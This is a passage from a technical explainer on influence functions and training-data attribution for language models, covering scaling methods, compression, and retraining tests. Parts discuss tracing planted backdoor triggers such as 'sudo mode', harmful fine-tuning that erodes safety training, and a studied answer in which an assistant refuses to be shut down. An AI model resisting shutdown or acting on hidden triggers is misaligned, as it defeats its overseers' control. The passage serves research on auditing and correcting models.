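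For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the exact curvature matrix would have $4.5\times10^{15}$ entries. EK-FAC instead stores $Q_A$, $Q_S$ and $\Lambda$, which together have $M^2+P^2+MP$ entries, or about 352 million. That is still 5.25 times the number of weights in the layer. The ratio is lowest, at 3, when a layer has equal numbers of inputs and outputs.

Finding the eigenvectors takes a number of operations proportional to $M^3+P^3$, but researchers do this only once per model. For each query, the rotations take on the order of $MP(M+P)$ operations. A training pass over $B$ tokens takes on the order of $MPB$, so each query requires computation comparable to processing about 20,000 tokens in this layer. This is a small fraction of the computation that thousands of LiSSA steps would take.

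### What EK-FAC leaves out

EK-FAC sets all curvature between different layers to zero, so it does not capture how a change in one layer could compensate for a change in another. Within a layer, it also leaves out any interaction that remains between the rotated directions. Fitting $A$, $S$ and $\Lambda$ on more data would not remove either error, because both come from the form of the approximation. The benefit of separating the layers is that an example's score becomes a sum of scores for individual layers.

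Many studies also leave out part of the network. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each token's representation separately. They held the attention parameters, which control how information moves between tokens, fixed. They say they did this partly because the perceptrons contain most of a transformer's parameters, and they accept that they probably miss some patterns of influence. The omission could matter for an agent, whose action may depend on connecting a customer's message with a memory entry thousands of tokens earlier.

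This omission isn't necessary, because the same steps apply to the ordinary linear layers in attention. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) includes these layers but still excludes the embeddings, the output head and the normalisation layers.

### Limiting the candidate documents

With these approximations, Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models they knew of in earlier influence-function work had 300 million. For their own largest models, they saved memory by splitting each layer's curvature into smaller blocks and ignoring the interactions between blocks.

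The training gradients still had to be computed. Doing this for every document in the corpus would cost as much as pretraining the model, which they estimated at millions of dollars, and a naive search would repeat the computation for each query. They used two shortcuts and searched only a fraction of the corpus.

As one shortcut, Grosse and colleagues filtered documents by their words before computing any gradients. They used TF-IDF, a standard text-search technique that scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, and kept the top 10,000 documents for each query. This limits the results to documents that share words with the query. Suppose the refund agent learned its generosity partly from a story about a hotel manager who tears up a bill nobody had complained about. The story contains neither "refund" nor "shipment", so the filter would probably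 remove it before its influence was calculated. Grosse and colleagues raise the same objection to their filter, since they were especially interested in cases where a model generalises between texts with few words in common.

The other shortcut, query batching, does not need the filter. A document's gradient does not depend on the query, so one pass over the documents can serve many queries if all the query vectors fit in memory. To make them fit, the researchers approximated each layer's query matrix as the product of two thin matrices, with rank 32. For the layer described above, that takes 655,360 numbers instead of 67 million, and they found a negligible effect on the scores. They could then hold hundreds of queries in memory at once. A new query after the pass requires computing all the document gradients again.

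### Storing projected gradients

An investigator who expects to ask many questions could store the training gradients to avoid recomputing them each time, but this requires a lot of space. At 16 bits per number, one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB, so a million take 14 petabytes. Grosse and colleagues rejected storage partly because loading a full gradient from disk took longer than recomputing it.

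Random projection shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers, for example from 7 billion numbers to 65,536. This approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, which are all the influence calculation needs once it has accounted for curvature. The sizes below assume a model with 7 billion parameters and sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a trillion tokens make 488 million examples.

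| Stored for each example | One example | A million examples | A trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, 16 bits per number | 14 GB | 14 PB | 6.8 million TB |
| 65,536 numbers, 16 bits each | 131 KB | 131 GB | 64 TB |
| 65,536 numbers, 1 bit each | 8 KB | 8 GB | 4 TB |

A research group can afford 64 TB of disk, but the projection matrix would have $4.6\times10^{14}$ entries, far too many to store. Practical methods therefore use more structured matrices.

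LoGra, the method in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), uses the same product $\delta a^\top$ as EK-FAC. It projects $a$ and $\delta$ separately and multiplies the results. Reducing the example layer's gradient to $64\times64=4{,}096$ numbers this way takes two matrices with 1.3 million entries in total, whereas an unstructured projection would need 275 billion. LoGra's designers wanted to estimate how much each text contributed to a model, as a basis for crediting or paying the people who supplied it.

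TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced along with the LDS, handles the Hessian after projection. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, projects the gradients, and corrects them with the inverse of the matrix $R=\Phi^\top\Phi$, where the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected training gradients. With 65,536 coordinates, $R$ has 4.3 billion entries and takes up about 17 GB at 32 bits per entry, which is large but workable. TRAK then averages its scores over several models trained on random subsets of the data. This is too expensive for a large language model, which developers can barely afford to train once.

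TrackStar, from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, dispenses with the extra models. It represents each text $z$ by

$$\bar G(z)=\frac{G(z)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert},\qquad G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt V}$$

and scores a training text by the dot product of its $\bar G$ with the query's. Reading the formula from the right, TrackStar first divides each entry of the gradient by $\sqrt V$, its typical size, which the optimiser had already estimated during training. This is a diagonal curvature correction, and making it before projection stops a few parameters with huge gradients from spreading into every coordinate. $P$ is the random projection to 65,536 numbers, and $R^{-1/2}$ applies half of TRAK's correction to each of the two texts.

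Chang and colleagues also changed $R$. Their queries all followed templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", and training texts that merely resembled the template kept ranking near the top. They mixed gradients from the queries into $R$, which reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common.

The final division by the length of $G$ makes the score a cosine similarity, between −1 and 1. Without it, a few texts with very large gradients rank near the top for many unrelated queries. But the normalized score no longer estimates how much a text would change the model's output, so a text that the model already fits almost perfectly can score high despite having little influence.

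With TrackStar, Chang and colleagues searched all 365 million texts (160 billion tokens) on which they had trained an 8-billion-parameter model, without using a word filter. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, put the index at up to 87 TB, which is the size it would have if stored as 32-bit numbers, with a terabyte taken as $2^{40}$ bytes. That is more than the 64 TB in the table, although the corpus has less than a sixth as many tokens, because storage depends on the number of texts and these averaged only about 440 tokens. Building the index still requires computing a gradient for every text. This takes roughly half as much work as training did, since training went through the corpus twice.

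### One bit per coordinate

In September 2026, Heo and colleagues compressed gradients much further. Their method, EOGP, rotates each layer's gradient with EK-FAC, keeps the 262,144 directions with the highest curvature, and applies half of the curvature correction. It then uses principal component analysis to find the 2,048 combinations of these directions along which a sample of training gradients is largest. It stores only the sign of each of the 2,048 coordinates, plus one number per layer for their average size.

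For instance, the method stores a gradient with coordinates 3, −1, 2 and −2 as the signs +, −, + and − with an average size of 2, then reads it back as 2, −2, 2 and −2. The query keeps its full precision. A query with coordinates 1, −1, 1 and 0 scores 6 with either version of the gradient, but one with coordinates 1, 1, 0 and 0 scores 2 with the original and 0 with the stored version.

Errors of this kind can cancel over thousands of coordinates, and the space saved lets the method keep more of them. In retraining tests on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, EOGP with 96 KB per example had a higher LDS than any rival compression method did with 1,536 KB. On the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, it reduced each gradient from 62.4 GB to 115.6 KB. The projection matrices, which all examples share, take another 481 GB.

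The tests on larger models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, involved no retraining. Heo and colleagues used 1,000 candidate examples and 100 queries to measure how well EOGP's rankings agreed with those of uncompressed EK-FAC. EOGP agreed better than its rivals at equal storage. They argue that this agreement is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy because, across 28 configurations on GPT-2, agreement on the top 20 examples had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the LDS. This argument assumes that a pattern found on one small model holds for much larger ones, and agreement with EK-FAC doesn't show whether EK-FAC's own rankings are correct.

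They report that building such a store for the 32-billion-parameter model took 0.247 seconds per document on one Nvidia B200 GPU. This includes computing the gradient, projecting it and writing it to disk, but not the earlier fitting of the curvature. The documents averaged about 500 tokens. At that rate, a million documents would take just under three days. A trillion tokens would take about 16 years on one GPU, or six days on a thousand, and the compressed gradients would fill roughly 230 TB.

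### What compression can lose

Random projection adds noise to every score. With 65,536 unstructured random directions, the projected cosine between two unrelated gradients is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{65{,}536}$, or 0.004. An error of this size is harmless for one pair, but among 365 million texts the largest error would be nearly six times the typical one, around 0.023, if the errors were independent. A text whose true similarity to the query was 0.01 could then rank below unrelated texts. The top of the list is reliable only if the most influential texts have scores well above this noise.

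Methods that choose their directions from data have a different weakness, which is that they can miss directions that matter mainly for rare behavior. EOGP keeps the directions in which training gradients are large on average, and Heo and colleagues fitted them on 10,000 conversations. If 400 rollouts out of a million taught an agent to give refunds, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about four of them. EOGP could easily drop the directions that matter mainly for refunds, and an investigator would lose the evidence they most want. The published tests would not reveal this, since the queries came from the same mixture of conversations as the training examples.

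How well one-bit storage preserves scores also depends heavily on how the coordinates are computed. On GPT-2, Heo and colleagues compared scores from one-bit and 16-bit versions of the same coordinates. The median correlations for EOGP were between 0.89 and 0.92. For a version of LoGra at 96 KB, the correlation was −0.36, so rounding to signs tended to reverse its scores. They tentatively suggest that EOGP does better because its curvature correction makes the coordinates more similar in size, so keeping only their signs loses less information.

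### Sampling instead of inverting

Bayesian influence functions avoid the Hessian altogether. Kreer and colleagues, whose preprint dates from March 2026, let the parameters wander at random around their trained values, $\theta$, and record the losses as they go. If the target $f$ tends to rise whenever the loss on example $z$ falls, then $z$ supports $f$. The influence is the negative of the covariance:

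$$\mathrm{BIF}_f(z)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),\,f(\theta)\big)$$

In the example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, suppose $\theta$ varies around the mean, 4, with a variance of 1/4, the value Bayesian theory assigns here. The covariance between the loss on 10 and $\theta$ is then $-6\times\tfrac14=-1.5$. Its negative, 1.5, is the effect of counting the 10 one extra time, so removing the 10 should lower the mean by 1.5, as the influence function also predicted.

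For a neural network, the method explores nearby parameters by taking small training steps with added noise and a pull back towards the trained parameters. After each step, it computes the loss on every candidate example and every query. It works for any differentiable model, including its attention layers, and needs no fitting stage. The same run also gives the influence of each training token on each query token, which would be impractical with EK-FAC.

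Kreer and colleagues report that the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models they timed. The comparison used 18 queries and 400 training sequences of at most 150 tokens. EK-FAC first had to fit its curvature estimate on a million texts, which accounts for much of the difference because there were so few scores to compute. The Bayesian method took 2,000 random steps and evaluated all 418 sequences at each step. Searching TrackStar's corpus this way would require running the model on all 365 million texts 2,000 times, while EK-FAC with query batching would need one gradient per text. Kreer and colleagues recommend the classical methods for large searches with many queries.

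The method's accuracy on language models is also in doubt. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 14 million parameters on Wikipedia text and searched widely over settings for the Bayesian scores. The best LDS they reached was 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for plain dot products between gradients, with no curvature correction. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling well in language models and expect to close it. Their scores matched EK-FAC's on a small image classifier, but the method was about five times slower there. They did not run retraining tests on the larger models for which they claim the speed advantage.

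### Access to weights, data and checkpoints

None of these methods works through a chat window or an ordinary paid interface, because they all need the model's weights and its training examples. Computing gradients requires the weights, and the Bayesian method has to change them and run the model again. A customer whose agent gave away refunds has neither the weights nor the training examples if the agent runs on a closed commercial model, so a larger computing budget would not help.

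An outsider with a model's published weights can compute the query gradient, but has no training texts to compare it with unless the developer has released those too. Kreer and colleagues note that the true training distribution is generally not public, and that fitting EK-FAC on a different set of texts changes its scores. The experiments above therefore used models whose training data anyone can download, such as OLMo 2 and Pythia, or a model that the researchers had trained themselves.

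Methods that follow training over time, such as TracIn and techniques that trace influence back through the optimiser's steps, also need checkpoints from during the run. Developers who publish a finished model often do not publish these checkpoints, and cannot supply them later if nobody saved them.

A developer could run the calculation for an auditor and share only the scores. The auditor would then depend on the developer's choice of candidate documents, layers and damping, any of which can change which examples rank highest. Checking those choices would require much of the access that the arrangement was meant to avoid.

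## Do influence scores predict what retraining would do?

An investigator who has the weights, the data and the checkpoints can compute influence scores, but it is less clear that the scores match the results of retraining. Since 2020, researchers have disagreed about how accurate the scores are and what quantity they estimate.

### What the damped formula estimates

The dispute began with *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020). According to *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025), that paper reported that influence functions cannot accurately predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Grosse and colleagues list three later papers that also found the estimates inaccurate for modern networks. In 2023, Park and colleagues found that estimators based on influence functions did poorly on the LDS for standard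 image and language tasks.

Bae and others had replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). Large networks do not meet the assumptions of the classical derivation, so researchers use the damped Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. *Steering by Influence* (2026) gives the upshot of the reply: the altered formula is the exact influence for a different object, the proximal Bregman response function mentioned earlier. Let $\theta^s$ be the trained parameters and $h_i(\theta)$ the model's output on training example $i$. The function gives the parameters that solve

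$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(h_i(\theta),h_i(\theta^s)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

$$D_i(y,y^s)=L_i(y)-L_i(y^s)-\nabla L_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s)$$

$D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, which is the loss minus its tangent at the old output. It is zero when the output has not changed and grows as the output moves away. The first two terms therefore keep the model close to its old outputs and parameters, while the last makes it fit example $z$ better, or worse if $\epsilon$ is negative.

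In the example with 1, 2, 3 and 10, suppose training stopped at 5. The divergence for every number is then $\tfrac12(\theta-5)^2$, so the terms for 1, 2 and 3 are smallest at 5 rather than at the numbers themselves. With no damping and $\epsilon=-1/4$ for the number 10, the response function moves the estimate from 5 to 3.33, and the influence formula, its linear approximation, predicts 3.75. Retraining to convergence without the 10 would give 2.

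For the refund agent, the response function adjusts the finished agent, whereas leave-one-out retraining builds a new one. If an early training dialogue changed what the agent learned afterwards, only retraining would reveal that effect. The reply by Bae and others explains why the scores and the retrained models disagree, but it does little to help a developer decide whether to delete the dialogue and retrain.

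### Poor results on fine-tuned models

The best-known negative result for language models comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Findings of EMNLP 2025). They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then scored the fine-tuning examples with LiSSA, with a faster approximation called DataInf, and with plain dot products between gradients. For comparison, they also ranked examples by representation similarity, which measures how alike two texts are in the network's internal activations.

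Each method was tested on three tasks. In the first, a few harmful question-and-answer pairs had undone the model's safety training, and the method had to find them. In the second, the method had to find training examples of the same class as the query, such as one of five emotions. In the third, the researchers had planted backdoors, phrases such as "sudo mode" that switch on harmful answers, and the method had to find training examples with the same phrase as the query. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the expected kind, with the range across the three gradient-based methods.

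| Task | Llama 2: gradient methods | Llama 2: similarity | Mistral: gradient methods | Mistral: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 93–95% | 98% | 83–93% | 100% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0–7% | 98% | 10–21% | 96% |
| Same emotion | 27–33% | 89% | 36–44% | 92% |
| Same grammatical transformation | 14–39% | 100% | 32–54% | 100% |
| Same type of arithmetic problem | 98–99% | 100% | 94–96% | 100% |
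| Backdoor, one trigger phrase | 72–73% | 100% | 79–82% | 100% |
| Backdoor, five trigger phrases | 26–43% | 100% | 16–20% | 96% |

In one case, the model gave instructions for insider trading. DataInf traced this to a request for three ways to recycle paper, while similarity search found instructions for stealing someone's identity.

One of the three causes Li and colleagues give is approximation error. They argue that the Hessian of a LoRA-tuned model has low rank, so almost every direction is flat, and in flat directions the damped inverse is close to $1/\lambda$. The formula then reduces to a dot product between gradients, which would explain why LiSSA and the plain dot product scored almost the same. But low rank is not enough, because the correction still matters if the gradients lie in the curved directions. With $\lambda=0.1$, the damped inverse multiplies a flat direction by 10 and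 a direction with curvature 4 by only 0.24. On a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the query gradient lay almost entirely in the curved directions. The argument works when damping is large compared with the curvature, which depends on the researcher's settings.

The next cause is uncertain convergence. The accuracy of the gradient methods was low and unstable as fine-tuning went on, but this may be fixable. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) present a method that doesn't use the Hessian. It subtracts the scores that the model produced before fine-tuning and averages the resulting scores over the training epochs. They tested it on tracing hallucinations (false statements) back to the training examples that contained them. The area under the curve averaged 91.6%, where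 50% is chance, and they report that the method also works across Llama 2, Qwen2 and Mistral models.

Li and colleagues consider the definition of influence the most fundamental cause, because changes in parameters need not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful data raised the success rate of harmful requests by 91 percentage points, while fine-tuning on harmless data raised it by 0.2, yet both moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because an influence score multiplies the movement by the query gradient instead of measuring its length, so two movements of equal length can have very different effects on the target.

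The study's title also claims more than the study tested. It did not test EK-FAC, it covered only LoRA fine-tuning on at most about a thousand examples, and it judged influence mainly by category. A harmful training example need not have a large leave-one-out effect on a harmful answer. If twenty examples all taught the model the same thing, removing one might change almost nothing, and an accurate score would be near zero. Similarity search, by contrast, is well suited to finding texts of the same kind. The only check that involved training was fine-tuning new models on the selected examples alone. Examples chosen by similarity produced better models for emotions and grammar, and all methods did about equally well for arithmetic.

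### Choosing the behaviour to attribute

Three of the four researchers returned to the question in September 2026. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that methods often disagree because they answer different counterfactual questions. Each counterfactual question has three parts: the behaviour to measure, the change to the training data, and the process that turns this change into a new model.

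The researchers first used a simple image classifier with a single best solution, so that they could compute each answer exactly and rule out approximation error. The ranking of training images changed considerably when the behaviour studied was the score of the correct class (its logit) instead of the loss. It also changed considerably when the intervention was giving an image more weight instead of removing it. Rankings based on one training step had almost no correlation with those based on the inverse Hessian. When the researchers kept the question fixed, they found that approximation error was a separate problem, which grew with the size of the change.

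They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions after planting a conditional backdoor. A trigger phrase led to a wrong answer in some contexts and was harmless in others, so a method had to find the poisoned examples without flagging harmless ones that contained the same phrase. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and was about 0.1 for a random one.

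| Method | Target: loss on the whole response | Target: logit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Dot product at the end of training | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| TRAK | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Representation similarity, which had done best in nearly every comparison in the earlier study, reached 0.49. It flagged harmless examples with the trigger about twice as often as random selection did, because those examples resemble the query even though the model didn't learn the behaviour from them. The best target also depended on what was wrong with the data. When the task was to find corrupted explanations instead of corrupted answers, the dot product did much better with the loss on the explanation as its target (0.60) than with the margin between the chosen answer and the alternatives (0.24).

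The researchers checked the result by retraining without the tenth of the training data that TracIn ranked highest using the answer logit. The backdoor's success rate fell from 81% of prompts to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions. This is strong evidence about a group of examples, but it supports TracIn more than influence functions, because the language-model experiment included no method with a full inverse Hessian. An image-classification experiment in which a fifth of the training labels were wrong did include one, LiSSA. Removing the 10% of images that LiSSA ranked as most harmful raised accuracy by 2.2 points after retraining, compared with 3.2 points for TracIn. Each method achieved its gain with the target that worked best for it.

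### Taking a property out of the training data

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues moved the test from fine-tuning to pretraining in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, removed every sentence they could find that had it, and trained one GPT-2-type model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. They kept the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the first model must have learned those from the removed sentences. A good attribution method should rank the removed sentences highly for these items. To isolate the property, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on an incorrect test sentence ("The boy hurt herself") from its influence on the correct version.

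In most settings, the removed sentences scored higher on average than the rest. Results for the ten highest-scoring sentences varied much more. With the best method and a corpus of 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86% of the top ten had the target property for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". For facts about the world, the figure was at most 35%. BM25, a standard keyword search, found the reflexives every time.

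However, a high-ranking sentence without the property isn't always a mistake. "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", and most of the other high-ranking sentences in the grammar tests had a similar partial cue. The results for facts are harder to interpret. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top-ranked sentences, and most of them fall into these two groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to dividing each score by the gradient's length, which boosts very short texts.

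K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while plain dot products consistently did worst. The curvature correction therefore helps in at least some settings, although the LoRA experiments suggested otherwise. The study used one random seed and scored a sample of 5 million sentences. It also retrained models only after removing a whole category, so it did not measure the effect of deleting just the highest-ranked sentences.

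### When retraining itself gives different answers

All these comparisons treat the result of retraining as the correct answer, but that result varies from run to run because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. Suppose the refund agent's refund rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across runs, and one dialogue raises the average rate by 1 point. Measuring that effect with a standard error of half a point would take 72 runs with the dialogue and 72 without it.

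Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". A method can predict the average effect of removing an example well and still correlate poorly with a handful of retrained models, so some of the failures reported since 2020 may reflect noise in the retrained models used for comparison. They propose distributional attribution, which predicts how removing an example changes the whole distribution of results over training runs rather than only the average.

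In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs. Similarly, removing a batch of dialogues from an agent's training data could leave its average refund rate at 80% over many runs, but with some runs at 60% and others at 100%. The LDS compares averages, so it would not detect the wider spread. On handwritten digits, influence functions identified images whose removal was predicted to reduce the variation between runs, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

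Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give influence functions a new justification by relating them to unrolled differentiation, which computes how the final parameters depend on one example's weight by applying the chain rule through every training step. They prove that under certain conditions, including shrinking step sizes and convergence to a local minimum, this derivative approaches the influence function as training continues, except for a component in the directions where the loss is flat. The proof does not require the loss to be shaped like a single bowl. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the derivative and the influence function rose to about 0.9 late in training. Developers of large models often stop training long before that point, so the theorem explains why influence functions can work in deep learning but does not guarantee that they work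 for a given model.

### Differentiating through the whole run

A researcher can remove the randomness, rather than average over it, by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) does this for a single 194-token passage, using two pretraining runs that are identical bit for bit until one row of one batch differs. Testing each further passage would take another run. Even with this control, the paper warns that its null results are not evidence that one example does nothing.

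*MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, fixes the same things and then computes the derivative of the model's output with respect to every example's weight. It works backwards through the steps that training took, which gives the exact derivative, while other large-scale methods approximate it. Each query needs its own calculation, which then gives a prediction for the removal of any subset of the data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes these predictions as near-perfect.

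The four numbers show why following the steps helps. If the estimate starts at 0, two steps with a learning rate of 0.1 bring it to 0.76.

| Effect of removing the 10 | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Repeating the two steps with its weight set to zero | −0.471 |
| Derivative through the two steps | −0.465 |
| Influence function at the final parameters | −2.31 |

The influence function overshoots because it estimates the effect of training all the way to the minimum, and two training steps end far from it. The derivative through the two steps is slightly off only because it is a linear approximation.

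MAGIC's success shows that a linear prediction from the current dataset can be good enough for predicting the effect of removing training data, at least in the cases tested. Much of the error in the earlier failures must therefore come from approximating the derivative and from comparing models that started differently. But *MathaMAGICal* (2026) notes that MAGIC requires training to be iterative and smooth, and that a quantity carried backwards through all the steps overflows over a full run. The original run must also be reproducible, including its data order. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their comparison because every query needs its own backward calculation.

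Fixing the randomness also limits the score to one training run, and an example that matters a great deal in that run may matter very little on average. Someone investigating why a particular agent gave a refund wants to know what mattered in the run that produced it, which is what MAGIC tries to estimate. A developer who plans to delete data and train a new agent from a different starting point needs the average effect over runs or, better, the whole distribution.

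### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

Luo and colleagues' abstention experiments, published in September 2026, test influence scores by retraining models on changed data. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines questions with no reliable answer, in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data from each end of the ranking, calling the highest-scoring examples "helpful" and the lowest-scoring "harmful". After changing the selected examples, they retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order.

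The scores did not reliably predict what retraining would do. Deleting helpful examples should have made a model decline less often, and doubling their weight should have made it decline more often. Instead, the effects were small and unstable, no better than those of randomly chosen examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Varying the extra weight produced no consistent pattern either.

The researchers had more success when they kept each selected question and replaced its answer. Answers that declined the question made the models decline more often, and answers that attempted it had the opposite effect. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than when the researchers replaced the answers to random questions. They repeated the experiment on the largest model, using refusals of dangerous requests. The table gives the model's score on HarmBench, a safety test where a higher score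 means a safer model. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change to the selected examples | Helpful | Harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the helpful examples lowered the score slightly, and doubling the weight of the harmful ones raised it, which is the reverse of the prediction. Rewriting the helpful examples to discourage refusal halved the score. Rewriting them to encourage refusal did little to raise the score and made the model do worse on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests. Its XSTest score fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

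Luo and colleagues caution that rewriting does not test the influence formula, because a new answer has a new gradient. The experiment shows that a developer who wants to correct an agent can use the scores to find questions where a different answer would change the model a lot. It does not show that the original answers to those questions caused the behaviour, and the deletion results suggest that many of them contributed little by themselves.

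Deletion worked well against the backdoor in Qwen3-8B, probably because only the poisoned examples taught it, whereas a model can learn to decline questions from pretraining and from thousands of other fine-tuning examples. The two studies also used different methods and targets, so they cannot establish that this explains the difference in their results.

### Which claims hold up

Suppose an influence method ranks one dialogue, written by a generous staff member, as the main source of the agent's refunds. This is very little support for the claim that the agent would not have given a particular refund without that dialogue. The usual scores approximate a response function rather than the result of retraining, and the true effect of one dialogue may be smaller than the variation between training runs. To support the claim, the developer would need a derivative through the original training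 run, or enough retrained models to establish an average effect.

Rankings are more useful for comparing groups of texts than for picking out individual ones. If dialogues from one team score much higher on average than the rest, that is a reasonable lead, because the controlled pretraining tests found this kind of enrichment in most settings. The ten highest-ranked texts may still be a mix of direct sources, partial cues and texts that rank highly because they are short. The ranking also applies only to the chosen target, as the backdoor experiment showed.

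The sign of an influence score is less reliable than people usually assume. Scores separated helpful from harmful images when a fifth of the labels were wrong. But for the behavior of declining questions, examples at the two ends of the ranking did not have the effects their signs predicted when researchers deleted or upweighted them. A developer who deletes "harmful" dialogues based on the sign alone could leave the refund rate unchanged or even raise it.

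Claims about groups of training examples have the best support, if someone tests them by retraining. The developer could remove every dialogue from the generous team, retrain several times, and do the same with random batches of equal size. If refunds fall only when the team's dialogues are missing, the retrained models are the evidence for the claim, and the influence scores helped choose which batch to test. A null result would be harder to interpret, because other data may have taught the same habit.

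## What have data-influence methods shown about language models?

Researchers have used influence scores to study what models learn from pretraining and how they develop unwanted behaviours in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. The evidence on post-training is stronger. Repeating the pretraining of a large model costs too much, so the pretraining studies mostly rank documents and read the highest-ranked ones. Post-training is cheap enough to repeat, so several studies from 2026 removed the suspected data, retrained the model and compared its behaviour before and after.

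### Many documents, each with a small effect

Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million pretraining sequences for the texts that most influenced particular answers. An influence score of 1 means one more copy of a text in the training data would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. In their 52-billion-parameter model, scores rarely exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to raising the probability by only about a tenth. They concluded that the answers came from the combined effect of many texts rather than from memorisation of a handful.

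The influence was still very uneven. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. If the refund agent's generosity came from pretraining in this way, an investigator could find texts that mattered more than others, but probably no single text that caused it.

The top-ranked texts also changed with model size. For the answer in which an assistant refuses to be shut down, an 810-million-parameter model's top 20 texts only shared short strings with it. One was a news report about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text came from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Larger models' top texts also depended less on style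 and language. But for simple factual questions, the top 100 texts often contained the needed information at every model size.

Grosse and colleagues infer from such lists that a model playing a role is imitating similar passages rather than carrying out a sophisticated plan. The lists are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Texts about wanting to survive would probably raise the probability of an answer about wanting to survive, whatever computation produced it. The assistant was also a fine-tuned model, while the scores came from the pretrained one, so they could not show anything fine-tuning contributed. The researchers also normally left out texts whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, so some of the lists' apparent relevance comes from selection. They could not tell whether the omitted texts were errors or real influences.

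More surprisingly, a text had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. One of the queries was "Inflation is often measured using", with the answer "the Consumer Price Index". By this finding, a sentence that mentions inflation before the index could have a large influence, while one that mentions the index first would have almost none. This is plausible for a model trained to predict what comes next, since only the first sentence trains it to predict the index after text about inflation.

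Grosse and colleagues checked their influence scores against the proximal Bregman response function. They did not retrain a language model without the texts they identified as influential, so their results don't show how removing those texts would have changed the model.

### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare factual recall with mathematical reasoning. For two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 questions of each kind. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations. Because answers differ in length and predictability, the researchers divided each influence score by the answer's information content (the negative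 logarithm of its probability).

A document that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to have a similar influence on answers to other questions of the same type with different numbers. This held in three of the four combinations of model and task. For questions about slopes, code or formulas for computing a slope appeared repeatedly among the 100 or so most influential documents. The answer to each factual question, however, depended on a largely separate set of documents.

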